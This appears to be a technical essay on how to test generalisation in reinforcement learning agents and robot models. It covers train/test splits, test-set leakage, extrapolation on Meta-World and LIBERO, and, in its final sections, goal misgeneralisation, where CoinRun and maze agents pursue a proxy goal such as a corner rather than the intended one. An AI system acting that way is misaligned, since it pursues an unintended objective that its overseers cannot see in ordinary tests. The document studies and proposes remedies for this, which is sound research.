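Whether such copies help the agent depends on what it has learned. A mirrored board needs mirrored moves, so an agent that replays a stored route will fail on it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) tested this with small language models that learn noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. One design split all legal positions at random, 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so nearly every test position had an equivalent in training. The other kept equivalent positions in the same set. The best model chose an optimal move in 74% of test positions under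 the random split and 71% under the stricter one.

The drop from losing all the mirror images was only three points, apparently because the models never learned that the boards were equivalent and so gained little from the copies. They chose corresponding moves on equivalent boards only 56.7% of the time for positions they had trained on, and 57.7% for positions they had not. A network designed to treat mirrored boards alike would gain much more from the copies, and its test would need the stricter split.

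### Choosing checkpoints and settings on the test set

A test set can give misleading scores even if no test level appears in training. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and try different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. If they use the test seeds to choose among these and then report the best score, that score will tend to overestimate how well the agent performs on new seeds.

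Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50% on new levels, and tests each one on 100 levels. By chance, their scores will typically land about five points above or below 50%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59% on the test but only about 50% on fresh levels. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the gap is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of options compared.

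The remedy is a third set of levels, the validation set. Researchers make every choice on it and use the test set once, at the end. Chen and colleagues followed this rule when they compared training recipes for image Sokoban. One recipe was a curriculum that gives extra practice on puzzles the agent often fails, and another added replay of the agent's past successes to that curriculum. The curriculum alone scored slightly higher on the 256 validation puzzles, 92.6% against 92.2%, and then scored 90.6% on the benchmark. The combined recipe scored 92.7% on the benchmark, so choosing there would have raised the reported result by about two points. On the sealed puzzles, the curriculum alone was ahead again, 85.3% to 84.4%. Each recipe had only one training run, so these differences are weak evidence about which recipe is better.

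Their validation set also had a weakness, because they separated it by seed. Its 256 seeds gave 249 distinct boards, of which 205 also occurred in the remaining training pool and six in the benchmark. The six hardly matter, but because of the 205, the validation score mostly measures performance on boards the agent may have practised. It is therefore a poor guide to which recipe works best on new ones. In their other experiments, the team recorded test scores every 10 to 25 iterations during development. They acknowledge that this let them peek at the test results, so they report the final checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score.

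Hyperparameters can also fit particular run seeds. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) described this as over-tuning to random seeds, in an experiment with a program that solves logic problems. Tuning on one seed gave the best tuning result, but that result didn't carry over to other seeds, even though the problem was the same.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that settings tuned on a few seeds can do much worse on new ones. They tuned PPO on Acrobot with several automatic tools and retested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. With one tuning seed, the evolutionary tool DEHB found settings with a cost (lower is better) of 71 on that seed and 341 on the test seeds. With five tuning seeds, the costs were 79 and 465. Random search did better on the test seeds, with costs of 78 in tuning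 and 137 in testing for one tuning seed, and 88 and 99 for three.

Tuning on more seeds is therefore not guaranteed to solve the problem, and only separate test seeds reveal it. Eimer and colleagues recommend defining the training and test sets before any tuning begins, covering the environment variations, the initial states and the agent's own randomness. The researcher tunes every method, including the competing ones, on the training set with the same tuning budget and reports results on the test set. Otherwise a new method can beat an older one only because its scores come from its tuning seeds while the older method's come from new seeds.

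### Splitting by layout

The direct way to prevent repeats is to split the layouts themselves between training and testing. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Sokoban in a study of language models that reflect on failed attempts and try again. They generated 10,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles, with no layout shared between the two sets. Each puzzle has one box on a board of 6 by 6 to 8 by 8 cells, including the border walls, and can be solved in at most eight moves.

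A split by seed would have failed here. A 6 by 6 board has 16 cells inside its walls, which allow at most 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 arrangements of goal, box and player, and about a third of the 10,000 training puzzles have this size. By the formula, at least 63% of new 6 by 6 puzzles, and at least 30% of new puzzles across the three sizes, would repeat a training puzzle. The paper describes no separate validation set, however. The team evaluated the models every five iterations and stopped training by hand, so the test puzzles may have influenced when each run ended. This could hardly explain their largest result, an increase in success from 6% to 87%.

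Other recent work splits tasks by ID. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, trains on 3,553 games of the household simulator ALFWorld and tests on 134 games with different IDs. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of simple science experiments, it uses no combination of task type, difficulty level and variation number in both training and testing. Such splits keep test tasks out of training only if tasks with different IDs also differ in content.

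*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) checks the examples themselves for overlap. In its benchmark, models have to work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The code generates training examples with seed 42 and test examples with seed 999, removes duplicates, and deletes any test input that also appears in the training pool. If too few examples remain, it generates more from backup seeds.

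A researcher can do something similar for a simulator by hashing the initial state. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The procedure below uses that number to assign each layout to a set, and returns a list of seeds that an ordinary simulator can use when it resets.

```
KEY(state):
    write the grid size, walls, goal, boxes and start cell
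    as text, always in the same order
    return the text

CANONICAL_KEY(state):
    make the 8 rotated and mirrored versions of state
    return whichever of their KEYs comes first alphabetically

SET_FOR(state):
    h = SHA256(CANONICAL_KEY(state)) mod 10
    if h <= 7: return "train"
    if h == 8: return "validation"
    return "test"

BUILD(name, size):
    seeds = empty list
    seed = 0
    while seeds has fewer than size entries:
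        if SET_FOR(GENERATE(seed)) == name:
            add seed to seeds
        seed = seed + 1
    return seeds
```

If seeds 17 and 5,204 generate the same board, both seeds go into the same set. Using the first of the board's eight rotated and mirrored versions as the key, as Nagar and Tan do for their game positions, also keeps those copies together. A researcher who considers a mirrored board a fair test can use the unchanged board as the key instead.

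This method also avoids the bias in the sealed Sokoban set. Every layout has the same one-in-ten chance of going into the test set, however often the generator produces it, so the test contains common and rare boards in roughly their usual proportions. The exception is a generator that produces a few layouts most of the time, because the proportions then depend heavily on which set those layouts land in.

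The key should include everything that affects the solution and leave out decoration, such as a random background colour. It should describe the full state, because two different mazes can look identical through the small window the agent sees at the start. The hash function must give the same result on every run, which Python's built-in hash for text doesn't do by default. When Chen and colleagues generated a harder set of Sokoban maps, about 7% of the maps could differ between processes until the team switched to a fixed hash.

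On the 8 by 8 grid, the plain key puts about 3,200 configurations in the training set and 400 in each of the other sets. If only the goal varies, the test set has about six goals. A list of 100 test seeds would not show this, because many of the seeds would share a goal.

Even when the test uses new starting positions, the agent may meet situations it saw in training, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure overlap after the first move. In the grid, an agent that starts from a new cell may step into one from which it has already practised reaching the same goal. The shortest routes for 200 training levels pass through up to 1,060 of the 4,032 combinations of agent cell and goal cell, about a quarter, and exploration adds more. To rule out this overlap, the researcher has to hold out whole goals by leaving the start cell out of the key.

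## Where the test goals lie relative to the training goals

A test goal that the agent never saw in training may be right next to a training goal or at the opposite end of the grid. Success on the distant goal supports a much stronger claim about generalization.

### Four ways to divide the goals

The 8 by 8 grid has 64 goal cells to divide between training and testing. The table gives an example of each kind of split. The central block is the 16 cells in columns 3 to 6 and rows 3 to 6.

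| Split | Training goals | Test goals | Claim that a high test score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals | 48 random cells | The same 48 | The agent has learned the goals it practised |
| New goals, same region | 48 random cells | The other 16 | It can handle other goals from the same generator |
| Gap (interpolation) | The 48 cells around the central block | The central block | It can handle goals that lie between familiar ones |
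| Outside (extrapolation) | The central block | The 48 cells around it | It can handle goals beyond the area it practised in |

In the random split, almost every test goal has a training goal in a neighbouring cell. In the gap split, the innermost test goals are two moves from the nearest training goal, and in the outside split the corner cells are four moves away.

An agent can do perfectly on new goals from the training region and badly on goals outside it. Suppose the training goals all lie in the left half of the grid, columns 1 to 4, but the agent can start anywhere. From columns 5 to 8, moving left always brings the agent closer to the goal, so it may learn to move left there regardless of where the goal is. In columns 1 to 4, it moves to the goal's row and then along that row to the goal. This policy takes a shortest route to every goal in the left half, including held-out ones.

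If the goal is in the right half, the same agent turns back as soon as it enters column 5. It reaches goals in column 5, but reaches a goal farther right only if it starts to the right of that goal in the same row and crosses it by accident. It therefore solves 528 of the 2,016 configurations with a goal in the right half, for a mean return of 0.26. Its mean return on held-out goals in the left half is 1, so testing only on those goals would not reveal the shortcut.

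How far outside the training region a goal lies also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose an agent trains with goals in the central block, starting from every cell, and observes only the goal's offset from its own position. It will encounter every offset of up to five cells in each direction. When the goals move to the surrounding 48 cells, about 76% of the test configurations begin with an offset the agent encountered in training. If the agent instead observes the goal's coordinates, all 48 goals are new to it.

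### Reachable and unreachable test states

An agent may also come across a test case during training without starting an episode from it. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) and *Explore-Go* both distinguish reachable from unreachable generalisation, using a definition of reachability from a 2023 paper by Weltevrede and colleagues. A state is reachable if the agent can get to it from one of the training starts. In reachable generalisation, every test episode starts in a reachable state, so every later state in the test is reachable too. In unreachable generalisation, no test episode starts in a reachable state.

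In the grid, a state consists of the agent's cell and the goal's cell, and the goal doesn't move during an episode. If the agent trains on a single level with the goal in column 6, row 1, it can walk to every other cell and so reach every test start with that goal, but it can't reach a state with a different goal by exploring. A training set of 200 random seeds covers about 61 of the 64 goals, so about 96% of new test configurations are reachable, although only 5% repeat a training level exactly. With ten seeds, about 15% are reachable.

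An agent may score well on reachable test states just because it practised them while exploring. On unreachable states, it has to apply what it learned elsewhere. Exploration can still help indirectly by giving the agent more varied examples, which is presumably why the 2024 title likens training on "irrelevant" states to data augmentation.

Whether a test goal is reachable from the training environments is separate from whether it is in-distribution. A held-out goal in the middle of the training region is unreachable in the grid, but *Explore-Go* counts a test on unreachable starts as in-distribution because the same distribution generates the training and test starts. In Sokoban the agent can change the layout by pushing the box, so a test board that differs from a training board only in the box's position may be reachable. The test board is unreachable if its box is in the middle and the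 training board's box starts against a wall, because the player can't pull the box away from the wall.

Tests on unreachable states can be hard even in small grids. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) uses "extrapolation" for any test from an unreachable start. Its agents completed at most 28% of the test games. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, which always take the action with the highest estimated value, completed almost none. The paper attributes this to the lack of randomness in their actions, which could help them recover when an estimate is slightly wrong.

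### What Meta-World's splits test

Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, has several of these splits under similar names. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced three that often appear in papers.

MT10 trains one policy on ten tasks, such as pushing an object, opening a door and closing a drawer, and tests it on the same ten, giving it the task's identity as an input. Yu and colleagues' paper is unclear about the goals, since it counts 50 variations of each task but also describes the positions as fixed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, run one evaluation episode at each of 50 goal locations per task and confirm that the training and evaluation tasks are the same. An MT10 score, such as the 68% that the best method reached in a later update of Yu and colleagues' paper, is therefore evidence that one network can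 learn ten skills together, but not that it can handle new goals.

ML1 uses a single task, with 50 object and goal positions for training and 50 held-out positions for testing. Yu and colleagues draw both sets at random, so the test goals are new but come from the same region as the training goals.

ML10 trains the agent on ten tasks and tests it on five others, with varying object and goal positions in both. None of the four grid splits corresponds to this, because a door and a drawer differ in more than position. The test is also much harder. In the same updated results, the best method, RL², succeeded 87% of the time on its training tasks and 36% on the held-out ones. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45, which has 45 training tasks, although Meta-World has changed enough that old and new scores are hard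 to compare.

### Agents that practise on the test goal

ML1 and ML10 are benchmarks for meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. At test time, the agent usually gets some attempts at the new task before scoring starts. In McLean and colleagues' procedure, it gets ten practice episodes and then three scored episodes for each goal location. The agent first encounters each goal during the practice episodes, so it is scored on goals it has already practiced.

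Practice on a goal can greatly raise an agent's success rate if the agent can't see the goal. Suppose an agent in the 8 by 8 grid sees only its own cell and has 20 steps per episode. In its first episode it can visit at most 20 of the 63 possible goal cells, so even a perfect search succeeds at most 32% of the time. An agent tested on the same goals without practice has the same limit. With practice, the agent can search the remaining cells in later episodes, and once it has found the goal it can walk straight there, since no cell is more than 14 moves away. After enough practice its success rate is 100%.

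Najar and colleagues' results show the effect of hiding the goal. Their agent has a memory that it updates as it acts. On the ML1 version of Push, where the agent doesn't see the goal, switching these updates off made it do much worse in the first test episode, and it hadn't caught up after 25 episodes. On ML10, they let the agent see the goal's coordinates, so it mainly had to work out which task it faced, and switching the updates off made little difference. McLean and colleagues, by contrast, describe meta-learning agents as unable to see the goal location. Two ML10 scores may therefore come from different problems, even with the same training and test tasks.

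A study that allows practice should report the number of practice episodes and, if possible, the score in the first episode. Without these, a reader can't compare a meta-learning agent with one that has to succeed on its first attempt.

### Robot-arm goals inside and outside the training region

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, compared meta-learning methods on all three kinds of new goal in two Meta-World tasks. In Reach, the arm moves its gripper to a point, and in Push, it pushes an object to a point. They divided the box of possible goals into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 small blocks. The 27 central blocks form the inner region and the other 98 form the outer region.

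In the standard split, the 50 training goals and 50 test goals come from the whole box. In the gap split, the agent trains on 50 goals from the outer region and is tested on the centres of the 27 inner blocks. In the outside split, it trains on 50 inner goals and is tested on the centres of the 98 outer blocks. The table gives success rates for seven of the nine methods, averaged over five training runs with different seeds.

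| Method | Reach, standard | Reach, inner test goals | Reach, outer test goals | Push, standard | Push, inner test goals | Push, outer test goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| MAML | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| PEARL | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Amago | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
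| CCM | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

RL², which stores its recent experience in the memory of a recurrent network, is nearly perfect on the standard split of Push but scores 0.79 on the inner goals and only 0.38 on the outer ones. MAML, which adapts by taking a few more training steps on the new task, has its largest drop on Reach, from 0.97 on the standard split to 0.56 on the inner goals and 0.48 on the outer ones.

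Some methods' scores don't drop. PEARL has almost the same score on all three versions of Reach, and VariBAD and CCM do better on the inner and outer goals than on the standard split. This isn't strong evidence that they extrapolate well, because PEARL fails about half the time even on the standard split, CCM fails at Push on every split, and VariBAD's gain on Reach is smaller than the variation between its five runs. With only 27 inner goals, the success rate there is also a rough estimate.

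TAVT, Kim and colleagues' own method, learns a numerical description of each training task and blends these descriptions into "virtual tasks", some of which lie outside the range of the real ones. The policy trains on both real experience and generated experience from the virtual tasks. TAVT's scores are very steady, but the comparison may favour it because Kim and colleagues adjusted several of its settings separately for Reach and Push, and ran the other methods with their default settings.

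The three scores for each method also come from three different sets of trained agents. The agents tested on the outer goals were trained only in the inner region, which is 22% of the box. RL² scores 0.38 on the outer goals, possibly because of the distance to those goals or because the narrow training produced a worse agent in general. Testing the same agents on new goals inside the inner region would help to tell these explanations apart. If they did well there and badly outside, the problem would be the location of the goals.

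The outer test goals are also close to the training region. For Push, the box of goals is 20 cm long, 10 cm wide and 1 cm high. The outer goals lie at most 2.2 cm from the training region, and 18 of the 98 are directly above or below it, 1 mm away. For Reach, the largest distance is 3.4 cm. Yu and colleagues give 5 cm as an example of the distance that counts as success in Meta-World. By that standard, an arm that went to the nearest point of the training region would succeed on every outer goal.

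With the same 5 cm threshold, an agent that ignored the goal in Push and always pushed the object to the centre of the box would succeed on all 27 inner test goals and 28 (29%) of the 98 outer ones. It would also succeed on about 78% of the goals it could encounter when training in the inner region. RL² scored 0.38 on the outer goals, not far above 0.29, so perhaps its agents learned to push the object roughly to the middle and made little use of the rewards to locate the goal. This is a guess from the geometry, but plotting where the object ends up for each test goal would check it.

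Kim and colleagues also split running directions and speeds. In one task, a four-legged robot trains on running at 0° and 90° and is tested at 45°, 135° and 315°. The 45° direction lies between the training directions and the other two lie outside them, so the average return mixes interpolation with extrapolation. In another version, the robot trains on four directions spaced 90° apart, so every test direction lies between two training directions.

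### Starting states from a wider range

Test starting states can also lie outside the training region. In Thrower, a ball-throwing task, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on ordinary starting states and then multiplied each test start by a number m between 1 and 100. If a coordinate normally varies evenly around zero, one scaled start in m will have that coordinate within its original range. With two such coordinates and m = 5, 4% of the test starts are inside the original region.

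These are the average returns on 100 test seeds.

| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Up to a multiplier of m = 20, widening the range of starts lowers the score by at most about four points. At m = 100, it lowers the score by between 9 and 17 points. The number of training seeds matters far more. At every multiplier, agents trained on one seed score about 50 points below agents trained on 100 seeds. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that more training seeds improve generalisation and that a wider range of starts makes it harder. In this table, the second effect is weak until the range becomes extreme.

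A multiplier is hard to interpret without the original range, though. If a joint normally starts within a hundredth of a degree of its resting position, a range 20 times as wide is still tiny. It would be more informative to give the test range in physical units, alongside the range of states the agent passes through during ordinary episodes, because the agent may visit a state in every throw even if no training episode starts there.

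### Robot models that reach for the old position

The worst recent failures on moved objects come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

On LIBERO, a popular robot manipulation benchmark, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, and the objects start in almost the same places as in the demonstrations. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the differences as too small to see. They built a version of the benchmark that changes one thing at a time, such as the objects' positions, their appearance or the wording of the instruction. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test mostly failed when the objects moved. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and the stronger π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

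When an object was moved, the models still sent the arm to where it had been in the demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues removed the object altogether, the gripper closed on empty air. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. In the grid's terms, the standard LIBERO test is close to a same-goals split, which can't distinguish a model that finds the object from one that remembers its position.

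A model may locate the moved object and still reach for the old position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always went to the old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Inside π0.5, the connections from the object's name to the image did shift to the new position.

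They then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. By a stricter count, the model made 29 successful reaches before either route was blocked. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so a test on familiar positions would have missed the conflict between the routes. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct route raised π0.5's success on moved objects in one group of tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%, with no further training.

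*RageVLA*, the November 2026 policy that trains on rearranged demonstrations and receives the objects' positions as an input, recovers more of the lost performance. When objects swap places, it succeeds between 36% and 94% of the time, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 8% to 38% for π0.5. Its developers work at a company and report one training run. They also measured how success falls with distance by moving the object to be picked up along each of the table's two axes and running 200 episodes per distance.

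| Object moved by | π0.5, first axis | π0.5, second axis | *RageVLA*, first axis | *RageVLA*, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26% |

A curve like this is more useful than a single score for "moved objects" because it shows the distances over which the claim holds. π0.5 handles objects moved by 7 cm, which a test at 28 cm alone would not have shown.

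The last row also contains episodes that no policy could solve. At 35 cm along the first axis, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the second axis, the test files move the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth file doesn't load. Without the impossible episodes, *RageVLA* succeeds 83% of the time at 35 cm along the first axis and 52% along the second, and π0.5 still scores zero. Anyone who tests on goals outside the training region needs to check that the goals are achievable, for example by running a planner that knows the full state.

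*RageVLA* improved mostly by enlarging the training region. Its training data put objects almost anywhere within the arm's reach, so its generator could have produced a swapped layout. The same layout lies outside the training region of π0.5, which was trained on the original demonstrations. The test compares two complete systems, and it doesn't show that *RageVLA* extrapolates better. Covering the whole table in training is still a good solution for a robot that has to work anywhere on it.

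Some newer scores are less informative about moved objects. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 62.2% overall on LIBERO-PRO, 8.9 points above the model it builds on. That figure also includes changes that leave every object in place, and OpenVLA gets 52% overall without solving a single test with moved objects. The strongest results come from a different kind of system, ASPIRE, which *RageVLA* cites as reaching close to full success on moved objects and changed tasks with its best language model. For each task, the language model writes a program and debugs it on practice layouts, which takes roughly an hour and $12 to $18 with the most successful models. Like the meta-learning agents in Meta-World, ASPIRE practises the task before its test, although on different layouts.

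## When the goal is always in the same place

In many tasks, the layout changes from level to level but the goal stays in the same place, such as the top right corner of a maze or the far end of a course. With a split over seeds, an agent in such a task can do as well on new levels as on old ones without having learned to look for the goal, even if the generator produces thousands of different layouts and no test layout appears in training.

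### Why the gap stays near zero

Suppose the generator for the 8 by 8 grid places the walls and start cell at random but always puts the goal in the top right corner. A researcher trains an agent on 10,000 solvable levels and tests it on 1,000 others, with no layout in both sets. At least two simple policies solve every level. A goal-seeking policy finds the goal in the observation and walks to it, while a corner policy walks to the top right corner without using the goal's position. Both earn a return of 1 on every training and test level, so both have a generalisation gap of 0. Adding seeds to either set wouldn't distinguish them, because the generator never produces a level on which only one succeeds.

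When the start and goal are drawn at random in the grid without walls, the goal-seeking policy still earns 1, but the corner policy succeeds only if the goal lies on its route. The start is seven moves from the corner on average, so the agent crosses an average of seven of the 63 possible goal cells, and its mean return is 7/63, or about 0.11.

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable in new levels but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in new levels has a capability failure instead.

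Fixed goals also occur in standard benchmarks. In DistShift, a Minigrid task, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava the agent must avoid never moves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this task as a case study and builds test versions with a random goal and moved lava. Its policies are decision trees, so a researcher can also see which object in which square each decision depends on and check whether the goal is one of those objects.

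### The moved coin

The best-known experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses one of them to explain the problem. In CoinRun, the coin is always next to the wall at the end of the level. Reaching it earns 10 points, and nothing else earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels, several times as many as agents needed to close the gap between training and test performance in the CoinRun experiments described earlier. When the coin was then moved to a random reachable place, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

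Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels made it rarer still.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a score on levels with moved coins needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level touched it a little more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

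Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, ten training runs and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Their agents also ran to the end, and earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Shah and colleagues then varied how far from the end the coin could be in training. When it could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agents later collected coins anywhere in the level. The possible positions were 10% of the level apart, so these agents had probably trained with coins at only three positions.

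That is a large extrapolation by the standards of the previous section, but CoinRun makes it easy. The agent starts at the far left, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that runs right until it sees the coin and then goes to it will succeed wherever the coin is, and training on three positions may be enough to learn this behavior.

An agent can often reach a moved coin without seeking it, so its score needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.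 In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

Their baseline is rough, because a policy that moves at random will die or get stuck more often than a trained agent. Testing the trained agent with an invisible coin is a better comparison, since the agent keeps its skill and loses only its information about the coin. The studies also score agents differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

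### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Langosco and colleagues did a similar experiment with a mouse that looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In the test, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged it up to size 16. Test performance on fully random positions improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the result for CoinRun's last 20%. The agent can probably learn to head for the corner and look for the cheese only when it gets close. This strategy earns the full return when the cheese is near the corner but fails when it is on the other side of the maze. Unlike in CoinRun, the agent doesn't pass the other possible positions on its way.

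### Distinguishing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training can produce this failure. They compare the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a margin C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The main exceptions are mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese.

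Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average training return is within ε of the best. They first prove that if α is no larger than ε, training could find a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level and falls short of the best return in deployment by more than βC.

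The proof is short. On the non-distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing. On the distinguishing levels it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon$$

In deployment, it can lose more than C on each distinguishing level, and these make up a share β of the total.

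If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the corner policy fails on all of them, it earns 0.99 in training, while a perfect policy earns 1. A training run that ends within 0.01 of the best return could have produced either policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the corner policy may earn nothing. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends on the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem doesn't model.

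### Why an ordinary test set misses the failure

If the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, distinguishing levels are just as rare in the test. The probability that a test set of M levels contains none of them is

$$(1-\alpha)^M$$

The table gives this probability for 100 test levels. It also gives the mean return, over many levels, of a policy that solves every non-distinguishing level and fails on every distinguishing one.

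| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Chance that 100 test levels include none | Mean return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

If 1% of levels are distinguishing, about a third of all test sets contain none, so the corner policy cannot fail on them. A researcher would need about 300 test levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing level, and about 3,000 if the share were 0.1%.

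Even when such a level turns up, it barely changes the result. One failure in 100 levels lowers the mean return from 1 to 0.99. A goal-seeking agent that gets stuck in 2% of mazes would average 0.98 and look slightly worse than the corner agent. If 10% of levels are of this kind, the corner agent's score drops to 0.90, but that score alone wouldn't suggest a problem, since the basic network in the earlier CoinRun experiments solved only about 90% of levels even with unlimited training levels. The problem doesn't show up in the generalisation gap either, because the training and test returns fall by the same amount.

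The researcher can solve this by deliberately generating levels with randomly placed goals and reporting the agent's score on them separately. Very few of these levels are needed when accidental success is rare. In the grid without walls, the corner policy reaches a random goal one time in nine, so its chance of succeeding on five such levels in a row is (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000. The test needs more levels when accidental success is common. An agent that hits the coin by accident 59% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent apparently did, has a 7% chance of succeeding on five levels in a row and a 0.5% chance on ten.

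A low score on these levels could also mean that the agent can't cope with them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this by also scoring their agents on the proxy goal, for example by counting how often the mouse reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy goal, so they could still find their way through the maze.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

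If distinguishing levels are rare, training can present them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A second algorithm, the adversary, picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret, an objective called minimax expected regret. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary will keep presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

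Their second theorem gives a guarantee for this objective. If the agent can see the whole level, there is a policy that acts optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within ε of this minimum has average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the one in deployment. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, because there may then be no single policy that is optimal on every level.

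Choosing levels by high regret rather than low return keeps the adversary from favoring impossible mazes, which have a regret of 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return instead, it filled its collection with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. These mazes made up about 80% of the collection in most of the runs on the corner task, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

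In the main experiments, agents trained in 13 by 13 mazes, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%. They were then tested on 256 levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing ones. In one task, the cheese was in the top left corner of the non-distinguishing levels. In another, the cheese lay on a dish in the non-distinguishing levels and away from the dish in the distinguishing ones. The third task rewarded the mouse for opening chests, which requires keys. Chests outnumbered keys in the non-distinguishing levels, and keys outnumbered chests in the distinguishing ones. An agent that had learned to hoard keys would waste time in the distinguishing levels.

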